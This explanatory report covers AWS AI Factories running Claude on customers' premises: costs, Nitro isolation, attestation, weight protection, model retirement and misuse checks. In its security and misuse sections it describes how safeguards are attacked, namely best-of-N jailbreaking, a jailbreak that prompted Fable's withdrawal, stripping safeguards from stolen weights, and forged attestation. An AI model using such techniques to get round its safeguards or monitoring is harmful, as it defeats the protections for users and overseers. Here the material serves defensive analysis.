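The other option is for a trusted community to share an AI Factory. Amazon's examples are government agencies in a national AI program and research institutions working with partners in a regulated industry. Suppose a finance ministry has a suitable data center and invites the tax authority and the statistics office to share an AI Factory there. The tax authority could ask Claude about a taxpayer's records without letting the statistics office see them.

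Sharing makes the equipment affordable for organizations that could not keep it busy alone. But the AI Factory is in the finance ministry's building, so the tax authority has to send its prompts outside its own premises. That is fine if the law only requires tax records to stay in the country or within the government, but not if it requires the tax authority to process them in its own building.

Who shares an AI Factory can also have legal consequences. Under the BDDK's regulation, several Turkish banks could probably share one as a community cloud. If a retailer or a hospital joined, the equipment would no longer be reserved for institutions that the BDDK supervises, so the banks could no longer use it for their primary systems.

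AWS has published little about how a community works from day to day. The members would have to agree on who signs the contract, how they split the bill, whose requests go first when the machines are at capacity, and what happens when a member wants to leave. Government agencies can often settle these questions through a common ministry, but competing banks would need a detailed agreement.

### What it costs

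AWS prices each AI Factory individually. The price depends on location, scale, chips, the AWS services the customer selects and the infrastructure it already has. By contrast, AWS publishes prices for its smaller Outposts product, so a company can estimate the price before talking to a salesperson.

KBY Technologies suggests that customers ask about the minimum commitment and what they will pay for the hardware, the models and the operation. These costs are worth separating because the hardware costs about the same whether anyone uses it or not, while the charge for Claude may rise with the number of tokens. A customer that pays by the token in the cloud pays nothing when it isn't using Claude, but an AI Factory customer would probably still be paying for the machines.

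A rough calculation shows why size matters. Analysts have estimated that one of Nvidia's 72-chip systems costs around $3 million to $4 million. At $3.5 million, spread over five years, the hardware costs $700,000 a year. Electricity adds about $120,000:

$3,500,000 ÷ 5 + $120,000 = $820,000 a year.

That is $4,100 per lawyer for a law firm with 200 lawyers, or $41 per employee for a bank with 20,000 employees, although the bank might need several such systems if everyone used Claude heavily. The real price will be higher, perhaps by a lot, because the figure leaves out cooling, networking, other servers, AWS's staff and profit, and whatever the customer pays for Claude itself. AWS may charge less for systems with its own Trainium chips, since it doesn't have to buy those from Nvidia.

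### Who is probably left out

The offering seems least suited to small organizations. Cornelißen writes that it is wrong for anyone without space for a cluster of AI chips. KBY Technologies thinks it is unlikely to suit a small IT operation, but notes that AWS has not said so. A regional hospital or a small law firm may have data just as sensitive as Akbank's, but far fewer users to share the cost.

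Customers that don't own a data center can lease space in one. For a medium-sized insurer, a room rented from a colocation company would satisfy most rules about keeping data in the country. It would not satisfy a rule that data must remain in a building the insurer controls entirely, since the colocation company usually controls the doors, the power and the cooling.

Smaller organizations may still get access through another organization, either by joining a trusted community or by buying software from a company like Forlex that has its own AI Factory. They would then depend on that organization as well as on AWS and Anthropic, and they should find out where their prompts go and who can see them.

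Organizations that need an air-gapped system, one with no outside network connection, also have reason to be cautious, because the design normally includes a link to the parent Region. AWS may make special arrangements for governments, since it has offered AI Factories for Top Secret work, but it has not announced any for Claude.

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and some other countries, and in September 2025 it extended this restriction to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those places. A Chinese-owned bank in Europe would therefore probably be unable to get Claude for its own data center, even if the building were suitable.

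Cornelißen points out that none of the three customers Amazon names is European. This doesn't show that Europeans are excluded, since the sample is very small and AWS may be negotiating with others. European organizations may also be more hesitant because AWS and Anthropic are subject to US law. For most of them, the practical first step is to read their own rules closely. If a rule only requires data to stay in the country, they can compare an AI Factory with a local cloud Region before paying for power and cooling.

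## How are the model weights and the customer's data protected?

When Claude runs in an AI Factory, the same machines hold confidential data belonging to the customer and to Anthropic. The customer's prompts may include credit files or legal documents, and Anthropic's model weights are its main product. AWS operates the machines, while the customer controls the building. AWS relies mainly on its Nitro System to keep each party from accessing the others' confidential data. There is fairly good evidence that AWS's own staff cannot read what the servers are processing, but much weaker evidence that the weights are safe from someone who can open a server.

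### What each party could gain

Someone who stole Claude's weights could use the model without paying for it, remove its safeguards or pass it on to a competitor. A large bank would have little reason to risk this, but a dishonest employee, a worker at a rented data center or a foreign intelligence service might. A single theft would be enough, because Anthropic could not disable a stolen copy.

The customer worries that Anthropic or AWS will read its prompts. Сизов mentions that they could use the text to train new models or to build products that compete with the customer's.

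AWS could gain from seeing both the model weights and the customer's data. Amazon develops its own AI models, including Ergo, which it announced on December 1 (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*), so Anthropic is trusting a competitor with its weights. AWS also runs the equipment that processes the bank's credit files. It would lose a lot of business if customers caught it looking at their data, and for many companies that is probably reason enough to trust it. Regulators tend to want a technical barrier as well.

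AWS's technicians must therefore be able to repair a server without reading its memory, and Anthropic must supply its model without getting access to the prompts. The hardest requirement is preventing the customer's staff from extracting the weights, because they may have physical access to the servers.

### How the Nitro System works

On an ordinary server, an administrator with the highest privileges can usually log in and read anything in memory. AWS designed Nitro to prevent this by moving the management of each server onto separate hardware and leaving out any way to log in. All virtual servers that AWS has introduced since early 2018 run on Nitro.

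The separate hardware consists mainly of Nitro Cards, small computers in the same enclosure as the server's main board. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that these cards handle all network and storage traffic. The most important card, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and AWS's management systems. For example, an AWS command to start a virtual machine goes to the controller, never directly to the processors that run the customer's software.

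The controller also checks the server each time it starts. It first runs code that the manufacturer built permanently into the chip, which checks the next piece of firmware before it runs. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that guards encryption keys, releases the keys for the next stage only if the checks give the expected results. The Nitro Security Chip holds the main processors in reset, so they can't run anything until the controller has checked their firmware too. If somebody has changed the firmware, the remaining data stays encrypted and the server drops out of service. If the checks work as AWS describes, a technician at the bank could not install altered firmware and then wait for the server to load Claude.

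Once the server is running, the Nitro Hypervisor divides it into virtual machines and isolates them from each other. AWS deliberately made the hypervisor very small. It has no shell for typing commands, no networking software and no general-purpose file system, so an intruder who got into it would find few of the usual tools.

AWS staff still have to maintain the servers, using a limited set of commands. Nitro checks who is making each request and logs it. AWS writes that none of these commands gives even the most privileged operators access to customer data. A technician could restart a faulty server in the bank's data center but could not look up what a loan officer had asked Claude.

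Nitro also encrypts stored data and much of the network traffic. The unencrypted keys exist only in the Nitro Cards' own memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, so a thief who took a storage drive couldn't read the data on it. Many of AWS's processors also encrypt their main memory. An older AWS post lists its Graviton2 processors and one family of Intel servers as doing so by default.

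None of this encryption can cover the calculation itself, because multiplying encrypted numbers isn't practical for a model of this size. The accelerator needs the weights and the prompt in readable form while it works, so the aim is to make them readable only there.

AWS updates Nitro's firmware and hypervisor while customers' virtual machines are running, using packages with a cryptographic signature that proves where they came from. This lets AWS fix a security flaw quickly on every server, including those in customers' buildings. Customers must also trust AWS's process for approving updates, because they will barely notice when AWS replaces the software underneath their workloads.

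### Proving which software is running

For especially sensitive data, AWS offers attestation as a way to decide when to hand over the encryption key. AWS describes attestation as cryptographic proof, available to any party, that a virtual server is running only trusted software.

Suppose Anthropic delivers its weights in encrypted form, and they should become readable only on a machine running approved inference software. Attestation could work as follows:

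1. Whoever builds the approved software calculates its fingerprint, a short number that changes completely if anybody alters even one character of the software. A key service stores this expected fingerprint.
2. When the machine in the bank's data center starts, it takes fingerprints of the software it has actually loaded. Its TPM signs the result.
3. The machine sends the signed fingerprints to the key service and asks for the key to the weights.
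4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only this machine can read. If somebody has added a program that copies the weights to a drive, the fingerprints differ and the machine gets nothing.

This protects the weights even from people who legitimately control the machine. In 2025, AWS extended attestation to servers with GPUs and AI accelerators and connected it to its key management service, according to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a DEV Community summary of an AWS talk. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends attestation for customers that want to keep their own administrators away from sensitive data.

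Wilson (2026), a senior AWS engineer, applied this to AI in a conference talk, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*. According to Wilson's slides, inference must happen without exposing the inputs or the model weights to operators, and attestation proves what is running. This is close to what Anthropic would need in an AI Factory, but Wilson was describing AWS's cloud in general. AWS has not confirmed that it protects Claude's weights on site this way.

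### What Nitro v7 adds

Amazon cites Nitro v7 as a reason for Anthropic's consent and writes that it "provides Zero Operator Access for AWS Trainium and NVIDIA GPUs". AWS uses this term for a design that gives its staff no technical means of reading a customer's workload.

However, AWS made almost the same claim in April 2024, when AWSInsider (2024) quoted it as saying that no Amazon employee had any mechanism to access data that customers send to an accelerator or GPU. AWS said this applied to all Nitro-based servers, including Trainium and several types of Nvidia servers. If that was true in 2024, Zero Operator Access for AI chips was not new in December 2026.

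The figures AWS has given for Nitro v7 are mostly about speed. Haranas quotes Garman as saying it supports up to 1.6 terabits per second of bandwidth, four times as much as the previous version. It also handles 50 percent more network packets per second. Garman praised Nitro's security only in general terms.

More bandwidth may still help with security. An UltraServer's chips constantly exchange intermediate results, and encrypting that traffic without slowing the model down takes fast hardware. In 2024 AWS named protecting the links between accelerators as one of its goals for AI security. Nitro v7 may finally do this well enough for Anthropic, but this is a guess. Another plausible reason is that attestation was extended to AI servers in 2025, between the 2024 claim and the Claude announcement. Attestation helps with the threat Anthropic cares about most, a customer trying to get at the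 weights.

In 2026, AWS released the Nitro Isolation Engine, the part of the Nitro hypervisor that keeps virtual machines apart, but it may not apply to Claude. AWS tested the software and also wrote a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that the isolation holds for every possible sequence of the covered operations. According to Wilson, the proof is 330,000 lines long.

According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. It shows, among other things, that no unauthorized party can read or change the virtual machine's private data. The proof assumes that the hardware and the compiler, which turns the source code into machine code, work correctly. At launch, AWS offered the engine only on servers with its Graviton5 processor.

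The proof does not cover Nvidia's GB300 systems, which use Nvidia's own Grace processors. It would cover a Trainium system only if the accompanying processor were a Graviton5. It also assumes that the hardware behaves correctly, so it can't rule out an attack by somebody who tampers with it. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proof, which would be useful because most of the evidence currently comes from AWS.

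### How Bedrock keeps prompts away from Anthropic

Keeping prompts from Anthropic is the easier problem, because Anthropic doesn't operate the machines. According to AWS's documentation for the cloud version of Bedrock, developers deliver their models to AWS, which copies them into a separate account for each developer in each Region. Only the Bedrock team can use these accounts, so developers can't see the prompts or logs. Amazon makes the same promise for AI Factories and adds that neither AWS nor the model developers use customer content for training.

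Nitro protects the contents of a virtual machine from the people who run the hardware, but the virtual machine that runs Claude probably belongs to the Bedrock team rather than to the bank. The owner of a virtual machine can normally log in to it, so Nitro alone would not stop a Bedrock engineer from looking at prompts, just as it doesn't stop the bank's administrators from looking inside the bank's own virtual machines.

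Amazon separately claims that Bedrock "also supports Zero Operator Access during inference". AWS has explained how this works in Mantle, the Bedrock engine that AI Factories probably use. It says it installs no remote login tools there, accepts only signed updates to the inference software, and uses attestation for the parts that handle weights and prompts. If this works as described, the Bedrock team cannot access its own machines.

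The words "during inference" matter because a service can keep its engineers out of a running machine and still save prompts somewhere else, where people can read them. Amazon's rules for Claude Fable 5.1 in the cloud allow staff to review stored prompts for safety. A customer should therefore ask who can log in and what Bedrock saves for the model it wants to use.

Organizations that share an AI Factory also depend on Bedrock to keep their Claude requests separate. If the tax authority and the statistics office from the earlier example run their own virtual machines, Nitro's hypervisor keeps them apart. But if both use Claude, one copy of the model may process their prompts at the same time, on the same chips. Bedrock's software must then send each answer to the right agency and keep out anything from the other's documents. AWS promises isolation between members of a trusted community, and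 its cloud service already separates customers, but the mathematical proof covers virtual machines, not requests inside Bedrock.

Customers can control the encryption keys to their stored data. AWS offers keys that its operators cannot access, and customers can also keep their keys in a system outside the AWS cloud. The bank could then make its stored credit files unreadable by refusing to supply the key. Controlling the keys doesn't hide a prompt from the machine that answers it, because Claude has to read the text.

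AWS backs the technical restrictions on operator access by including them in its service terms, as AWS and Wilson both point out, so a customer could take legal action if AWS broke them. The news site The Register prefers the technical barrier to a commitment not to store data, which it calls "a promise rather than a technical barrier" in a passage quoted by Cornelißen. The distinction is useful, but customers can't easily inspect the barrier. They would have to take less on trust if AWS let them check attestation results for the machines that run Claude.

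AWS and Anthropic promise that customers' workloads are completely isolated and inaccessible to both companies. The promise is credible for AWS's cloud, where Nitro has been in use for years, but nobody outside the companies has published a test of it in an AI Factory. Wheatley therefore goes too far in writing that customers "can rest assured" that their workloads are protected in this way.

### What Anthropic requires

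Amazon does not describe the security requirements it says AWS meets. Its account of why Anthropic agreed would be more convincing if it came from Anthropic, which has more to lose if the weights leak. Still, Anthropic did agree, so it must consider the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's earlier publications are a guide to what it probably asked for. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it began applying a stricter security standard called ASL-3, which aimed to protect the weights from criminal groups, corporate spies and most other attackers, but not from the most capable state hackers. Anthropic said it used more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights. Its policy also covered models running in a partner's environment, and required Anthropic to document how they would meet the standard there. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026,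 so these details show the kind of protection it wants but may not match its current rules exactly.

One of the controls, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, could work well in a customer's building. Weights are very large and answers are very small. Take the made-up model from earlier, with one terabyte of weights. Over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours:

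8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds.

Now suppose the AI Factory produces 10,000 tokens of text per second for all its users, at about four bytes per token. That is only 40,000 bytes per second. If the system let out no more than this, the same theft would take most of a year:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 40,000 bytes per second = 25,000,000 seconds, or about 290 days.

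A real limit would have to be looser because traffic varies, but even at ten times this speed the thief would need about a month. AWS could build such a limit into the equipment so that it works in any building. Signed software, attestation and a rule requiring two people to approve the use of a key would also work in any building.

Other controls depend on where the hardware is. Anthropic can screen its own employees and lock down their laptops, but it can't do the same for a customer's staff, such as a bank's electricians. It could require the customer, directly or through AWS, to install cameras or accept inspections, but neither company has announced such conditions.

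In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for "confidential inference" on machines that hold both a model owner's weights and a customer's prompts. The weights and prompts stay encrypted except inside a protected environment whose software has been verified by attestation. Nitro's attestation follows the same idea, so Anthropic may have asked for something similar here.

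The offering goes against one common piece of advice. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND recommended that developers keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Each AI Factory with Claude adds another copy in another building. AWS can monitor the machines remotely, but dozens of customers would mean dozens of sites, and attackers would be most drawn to the least careful one.

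### What NCC Group reviewed

Of the four items Wilson lists as validation, only one is an outside review of Nitro, a 2023 report that AWS commissioned from the British cybersecurity company NCC Group. In the French version of the report, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, Redford and Kuan (2023) examined seven of AWS's claims. The most important were that no AWS employee can log in to a Nitro server and that no management command can reach customer content. AWS also claimed that it logs every use of these commands and that no employee can put software directly onto a server.

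NCC Group concluded that Nitro's design fully supports all seven claims. It found no emergency procedure that would let AWS staff bypass the protections, although many companies keep one for serious failures. An operator's permission to use the management commands expires quickly, and AWS limits how many servers one operator can affect in a given period, so a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure. The claims about storage apply only to encrypted volumes, and customers can choose unencrypted ones.

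The reviewers had good access to AWS's engineers, including Nitro's lead engineer, and to internal design documents. But they relied on interviews, documents and shared screens, did not test any equipment, and wrote that they could not confirm that the real system matched its design. Their review did not cover the Nitro Cards and their firmware, the hypervisor, or the physical security of AWS's data centers. They also did not assess how well the secure start-up process would withstand an attacker with physical access.

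The review is useful evidence for a bank worried about AWS staff reading its prompts. It provides little evidence about whether a customer could steal Claude's weights, because all seven claims concern what AWS and its employees can do. It is also more than three years old and predates AI Factories, Nitro v7 and attestation for AI servers.

AWS sometimes describes NCC Group's review too broadly. AWS writes on its security blog that NCC Group "has validated the design of the Nitro System", which is roughly right. According to Wilson's slides, NCC Group "affirmed all Nitro System security claims", but it reviewed only seven claims, mostly about the management commands. The other items on Wilson's list are two AWS papers and AWS's service terms. Cornelißen looked for an independent check of Zero Operator Access and found none. That conclusion is a little too harsh given NCC Group's work, but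 fair for the version that runs in customers' buildings.

### When an attacker can touch the servers

In its own data centers, AWS supplements Nitro with physical security. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes guards, video surveillance and biometric checks. Staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach the data center floor, and visitors always have an escort. AWS keeps control of storage devices that have held customer data until it has securely wiped or destroyed them.

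In an AI Factory, the bank's guards decide who enters the building, and AWS's technicians may need an escort. This helps protect the bank's prompts, because AWS employees can't get to the servers unnoticed. It is a disadvantage for Anthropic, because the people guarding its weights work for the bank.

Many processors have features that encrypt main memory and isolate sensitive work, much as Nitro does. In autumn 2025, several research teams, including researchers at KU Leuven, the University of Birmingham, Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that they could defeat such features on Intel and AMD processors if they had physical access to the servers. The equipment cost about $50 in one case and less than $1,000 in others. One team also forged attestation evidence, which undermined the protection of Nvidia GPUs that relied on it. Intel and AMD responded that they do not design these features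 to withstand physical attacks.

The researchers did not attack Nitro, and several things would make it harder to steal from an AI Factory than from their test machines. Nitro keeps its most important keys on its own cards, separate from the main processors. The accelerators hold the weights in memory inside the chip package, which is much harder to reach than an ordinary server's memory modules. The weights are also spread over several chips. According to NCC Group, Nitro's checks prevent anyone from moving a component to another environment and running it there, so a stolen card should be useless.

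False attestation would be more worrying, because an attacker might not have to touch the accelerators. If the key service accepted the attacker's machine as genuine, it could send that machine the key to the weights. AWS can reduce this risk by accepting requests only from known machines in known places, but it has not explained what it does in AI Factories.

The research shows that encryption and attestation are not enough against a patient attacker with access to the room, though it doesn't show that anyone can steal Claude from a customer's data center. The data center still needs locks, cameras, seals and someone who notices when a server goes offline without explanation. This kind of attack takes time, and requiring two people to be present whenever anyone opens a rack leaves an attacker very little.

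AWS faced a similar problem with Outposts, which also uses Nitro servers. In Outposts, a separate device called the Nitro Security Key helps protect the encrypted drive that holds the server's firmware, and the customer is responsible for the site's physical security. AWS has not said whether AI Factories use the same device or divide responsibility the same way. Anthropic may have insisted on stricter protection, because the weights of a leading AI model are worth far more than a typical company's server.

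### Who holds the keys to the weights?

It is not publicly known who controls the keys that decrypt Claude's weights on site. AWS covers customers' keys in its June FAQ but doesn't mention keys to the models. Cornelißen found no information on who owns the weights, but Anthropic almost certainly owns them, since it has always licensed Claude rather than sold it.

If AWS controls the keys, Anthropic has to trust AWS about as much as it already does in the cloud. This would be the simplest arrangement, and it fits Bedrock's practice of copying models into accounts that AWS manages. An AWS employee or an intruder with enough control over the key service might be able to release a key to the wrong machine, so Anthropic would want strict rules for changing the service's settings.

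If Anthropic controls the keys, AWS can't decrypt the weights without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic could check the attestation evidence itself and refuse machines that look suspicious. But the customer's service would then depend on Anthropic's systems as well as AWS's. If a server in the bank's building restarted while Anthropic's key service was down, Claude might not come back until the key service did.

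The companies could also split control of the keys so that both must approve. This would be the safest choice for the weights, because a thief would have to deceive or corrupt people at both companies. The customer almost certainly doesn't hold the keys under any arrangement, since it could then copy the model.

Customers don't need every security detail to protect their own data, and the companies have good reason to keep some secret. But before signing, a customer should find out whether its staff may enter the room without AWS, what AWS's cameras and sensors record there, and who keeps a broken drive. It should also ask who is liable if the model weights leak from its building. A bank that uses an AI Factory to keep its own data on site would also be holding Anthropic's weights, and its insurer will want to know what happens if someone steals them.

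## How are models updated, withdrawn and checked for misuse?

AWS and Anthropic decide which Claude models an AI Factory gets, and AWS maintains them. Neither company has described how AWS installs or removes a model on site. Misuse checks for Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are probably much the same as in the cloud, because AWS doesn't routinely store their prompts there either. Checking Fable for misuse is harder, because Anthropic's rules require someone to keep its prompts for up to 30 days.

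### How a new model arrives

New models come to AI Factories when they appear in AWS Regions, according to Cornelißen, who cites Anthropic's page on the offering. This could mean the same day or some time later, and AWS doesn't launch every model in all Regions at once. Claude Opus 4.7 launched on Bedrock on April 16, 2026, in US East, Tokyo, Ireland and Stockholm, according to AWS News Feed (2026), a site that collects AWS's announcements. If an AI Factory can't get a model before its parent Region does, one connected to São Paulo would not have received Opus 4.7 that day.

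Before a closed-weight model can run in an AI Factory, AWS validates it with the developer. The model also has to work with Bedrock's distributed inference engine, so some older versions of Claude may never be available on site. Opus 4.7 could probably be made available, since AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7 is now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes it as running on Bedrock's "next-generation inference engine".

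Nobody has publicly described how the weights reach an AI Factory. In the cloud, Anthropic delivers a model to AWS, which copies it to each Region, so the simplest method would be to send another copy from the parent Region over the existing link. The hypothetical one-terabyte model would take only about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second, so size would not be an obstacle.

AWS could also send technicians with the weights on encrypted drives. Either way, it would have to choose between keeping a copy in the building and fetching the weights again whenever the machines restart. A local copy makes recovery faster and keeps Claude working if the link is down, but it could be stolen.

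How Claude's weights are deleted is just as unclear. Weights in a chip's memory disappear when the power goes off, but copies on drives remain until somebody erases them. If those copies are encrypted, AWS can make them unreadable by destroying the key, a common method in cloud computing. AWS has not confirmed that it does this with Claude. KBY Technologies advises customers to ask what happens to their data and the hardware if they leave. Anthropic presumably also wanted to know what would happen to its weights.

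### Who chooses the models

A customer can choose among the models that AWS and Anthropic offer at its site, and its administrator can block any of them, but the customer can't add a Claude model that the two companies haven't released there. According to Cornelißen, Fable's availability depends on the country. This makes it more likely that when Wheatley wrote that Fable was available in a limited number of regions, the word meant parts of the world, not AWS Regions. KBY Technologies lists Fable among the on-site models without mentioning any restriction, so its readers may assume that Fable is available everywhere.

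US export controls are a more likely reason for a limit by country than the extra policies on Fable, which apply everywhere. In June 2026, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all users' access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, three days after the models became available on Bedrock. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic cited a US government export control directive. Other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

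Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both back by July 1. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the controls were prompted by a particular jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks this technique "in over 99% of cases".

An AI Factory could worry export officials more than a cloud service does, because it puts a copy of the weights in a foreign building that AWS doesn't guard. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and that Fable has additional safeguards, mainly for cybersecurity and biology. If those safeguards are separate filters, someone who stole Fable's weights would have roughly what Anthropic gives only to approved Mythos users. Anthropic or the US government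 might accept that risk in some countries and not in others. This is an inference, because neither company has published a list of countries or a reason for the limit.

### How Bedrock retires a model

AWS has two sets of retirement rules for Bedrock in the cloud, depending on when AWS launched the model. *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers models launched before September 7, 2026, and AWS promises to keep each one available for at least 12 months. A model starts as "Active", becomes "Legacy" when AWS gives notice of its retirement, and then reaches its end of life.

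The Legacy stage for these models lasts at least six months. According to *Understanding Amazon Bedrock model lifecycle*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, customers can't buy new reserved throughput for at least the first three months. A "public extended access" period then lasts at least three more months, when AWS may change the price and is unlikely to approve requests for higher usage limits.

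Each model launched since September 7 has its own end-of-life terms. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, the model's card, a short information page, lists the earliest possible end-of-life date and the notice period. The notice period is six months for most models and 45 days for others.

Opus 4.7 falls under the older rules. Its end of life can come no earlier than the later of two dates:

- 12 months after launch, which is April 16, 2027
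- six months after AWS makes it Legacy.

If AWS gave Opus 4.7 Legacy status on January 15, 2027, for example, extended access could begin on April 15 and AWS could withdraw the model on July 15. AWS does not move customers to a newer model automatically, so if a bank forgot to update its loan assistant, the assistant's requests to Opus 4.7 would fail after July 15.

AWS sometimes keeps models only a little longer than it has to. At the end of October 2025, it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet Legacy status and told customers to migrate before April 28, 2026, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. The model came out in February 2025, so customers had it for about 14 months. Opus 4.7 could already be close to retirement by the time an AI Factory ordered now is ready, so the customer would do better to plan for a newer version.

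### Do the same dates apply on site?

Neither Anthropic nor AWS has announced a schedule for retiring Claude models in AI Factories. AWS would probably set the dates, since Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* explains that partners set them on the platforms they operate. Using the cloud schedule would be easiest for AWS, because otherwise it would have to keep old versions of Claude working with new versions of its inference software in many separate buildings.

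Customers have a fair argument for keeping old models longer. An old model in the cloud occupies chips that AWS could use for a newer one, but in an AI Factory the customer is paying for the chips. A bank may also spend months testing a model before using it to help assess loans, and would not want to repeat the tests every year. AWS's May 2026 rules allowed an exception for customers that had "a private arrangement" with the model's developer for continued access. An AI Factory already requires a negotiated contract, and those negotiations would be a good time to ask for such an arrangement.

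Changing models also takes spare capacity, because a careful customer runs the old and new versions side by side for a while and compares their answers. On an UltraServer, two copies of the one-terabyte model would fill about 10 percent of the memory. On the eight-chip Nvidia server from the earlier example, they would fill nearly all the memory, leaving room for about five long documents in use at once instead of 50.

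Notice periods don't protect customers from a sudden withdrawal like the one in June. AWS could withdraw an on-site model remotely by blocking requests to it or refusing to release the key to its weights. Whether an AI Factory contract limits this is not public.

### Firmware, software and new chips

AWS can update Nitro without interrupting customers' work, but updating the accelerators' own firmware and drivers usually means stopping whatever is running on the chip. In a Region, AWS can send requests to other machines in the meantime. A customer with a single UltraServer may have nowhere else to send them, so it should ask how much notice it gets and whether it can choose when updates happen.

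Updating the inference software can also occasionally change the wording of an answer, even though the weights are the same, because the new version may round numbers differently. Most users will never notice, but a bank that has to reproduce an old decision for its regulator might. AWS has not said whether customers can postpone such an update or will be told about it in advance.

The contract terms for chips are only partly public. Wheatley writes that AWS handles "lifecycle management", and AWS backs its services with service level agreements, so it presumably replaces a broken accelerator at its own expense. AWS adds newer chips through a contract addendum, so the customer probably negotiates and pays for each new generation. The FAQ covers adding chips but not removing old ones, so it's unclear whether a customer can return Trainium2 machines and stop paying for them.

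The chips installed at a site could limit which Claude models it can run. AWS has not promised that every future model will work on every generation of chips it has installed. If a new Opus needed more memory than a customer's machines had, its release in the parent Region would be of little use to that customer until they bought new equipment and perhaps added power and cooling.

### How AWS looks for misuse in the cloud

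AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for activity that breaks AWS's terms or the model developer's. If the checks find a possible violation, AWS may email the customer to ask about its use of Bedrock. AWS can suspend access to one model or all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't reply. AWS also checks images for apparent child sexual abuse material, and may block the request, store and review the image, and report it to the authorities.

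How much text AWS stores depends on the model. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may read what a classifier flags. AWS lists no such storage for Opus, Sonnet or Haiku, so a bank would not avoid a 30-day archive by moving from Opus in the cloud to Opus in its own building.

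Zero Operator Access restricts people, not software, so it doesn't rule out automated checks. A filter on the same protected machine could read a prompt, block it and delete it without any employee seeing the text. AWS could use such a filter in an AI Factory, but human review would require an exception.

### Why Anthropic wants to keep Fable's prompts

Anthropic introduced its retention rule on June 9, 2026, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one gets through. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of attempts and each attempt has an independent chance of success. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

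1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration. But a filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect that the same account has just tried 99 similar ones. Anthropic also wants to find spying and extortion campaigns that criminals or governments spread over many sessions. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) adds that attackers sometimes steal a company's login details, which is hard to detect without watching for unusual traffic.

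The rule has become less strict for customers since June. Fable 5 launched on Bedrock with the "provider_data_share" setting, which let AWS share data with Anthropic. InfoQ advised teams that had switched it on to restore zero retention after the model's withdrawal. In September, Fable 5.1 required only "aws_review", in which AWS keeps the text for human safety review and doesn't have to share it with Anthropic, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, another repost from AWS.

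The same month, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had developed with more than 100 customers. Under EFS, a company can keep the stored prompts in its own cloud account and encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze recent traffic and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the traffic. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses "on their own servers". These "servers" are probably a customer's account with a cloud company, since Anthropic had described storage such as Amazon S3 in September.

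Until EFS is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, but only through December 31, 2026. After that, the 30-day storage will apply to them too. An organization that orders an AI Factory now will receive it after the exemption ends. The exemption also covers only internal use, so it might not have helped a company like Forlex, which sells its software to law firms. Anthropic says it is working to support such third-party products under EFS.

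### Fable in an AI Factory

Anthropic wrote in June that its retention rule applies "on every platform where these models are offered". Read literally, this includes AI Factories. But Claude was not yet available there, and Anthropic may have made an exception since.

EFS looks like the natural solution, but its published design doesn't quite fit. Ordinary S3 storage would send every prompt to the parent Region, though the on-site S3 Express One Zone might work instead. The space would be easy to find. If a bank's 20,000 employees each exchanged 50,000 tokens a day with Claude, at about four bytes per token, 30 days of text would take up

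20,000 × 50,000 × 4 bytes × 30 = 120 gigabytes.

That fits on one ordinary drive. Even if AI agents produced a hundred times as much text, the bank would need only 12 terabytes.

Analyzing the stored text is harder. Anthropic's detection software has to read the text, so it would also have to run in the bank's building, and Anthropic would have to update it there as attackers changed their methods. AWS should be able to install and update the software with the same system it uses to deliver models. Neither company has announced such a setup, and the work involved may be another reason why Fable is less widely available than the other models.

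### Which checks work without a human reader

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with things like biological weapons. This behavior is built into the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on a connection to Anthropic. Because refusals are imperfect, Anthropic also adds classifiers to its strongest models.

Those classifiers could also run on site, since a classifier is usually much smaller than the model it protects. Fable's safeguards would do little without them, so Anthropic probably requires them wherever it allows Fable. Neither Anthropic nor AWS has confirmed which classifiers an AI Factory contains.

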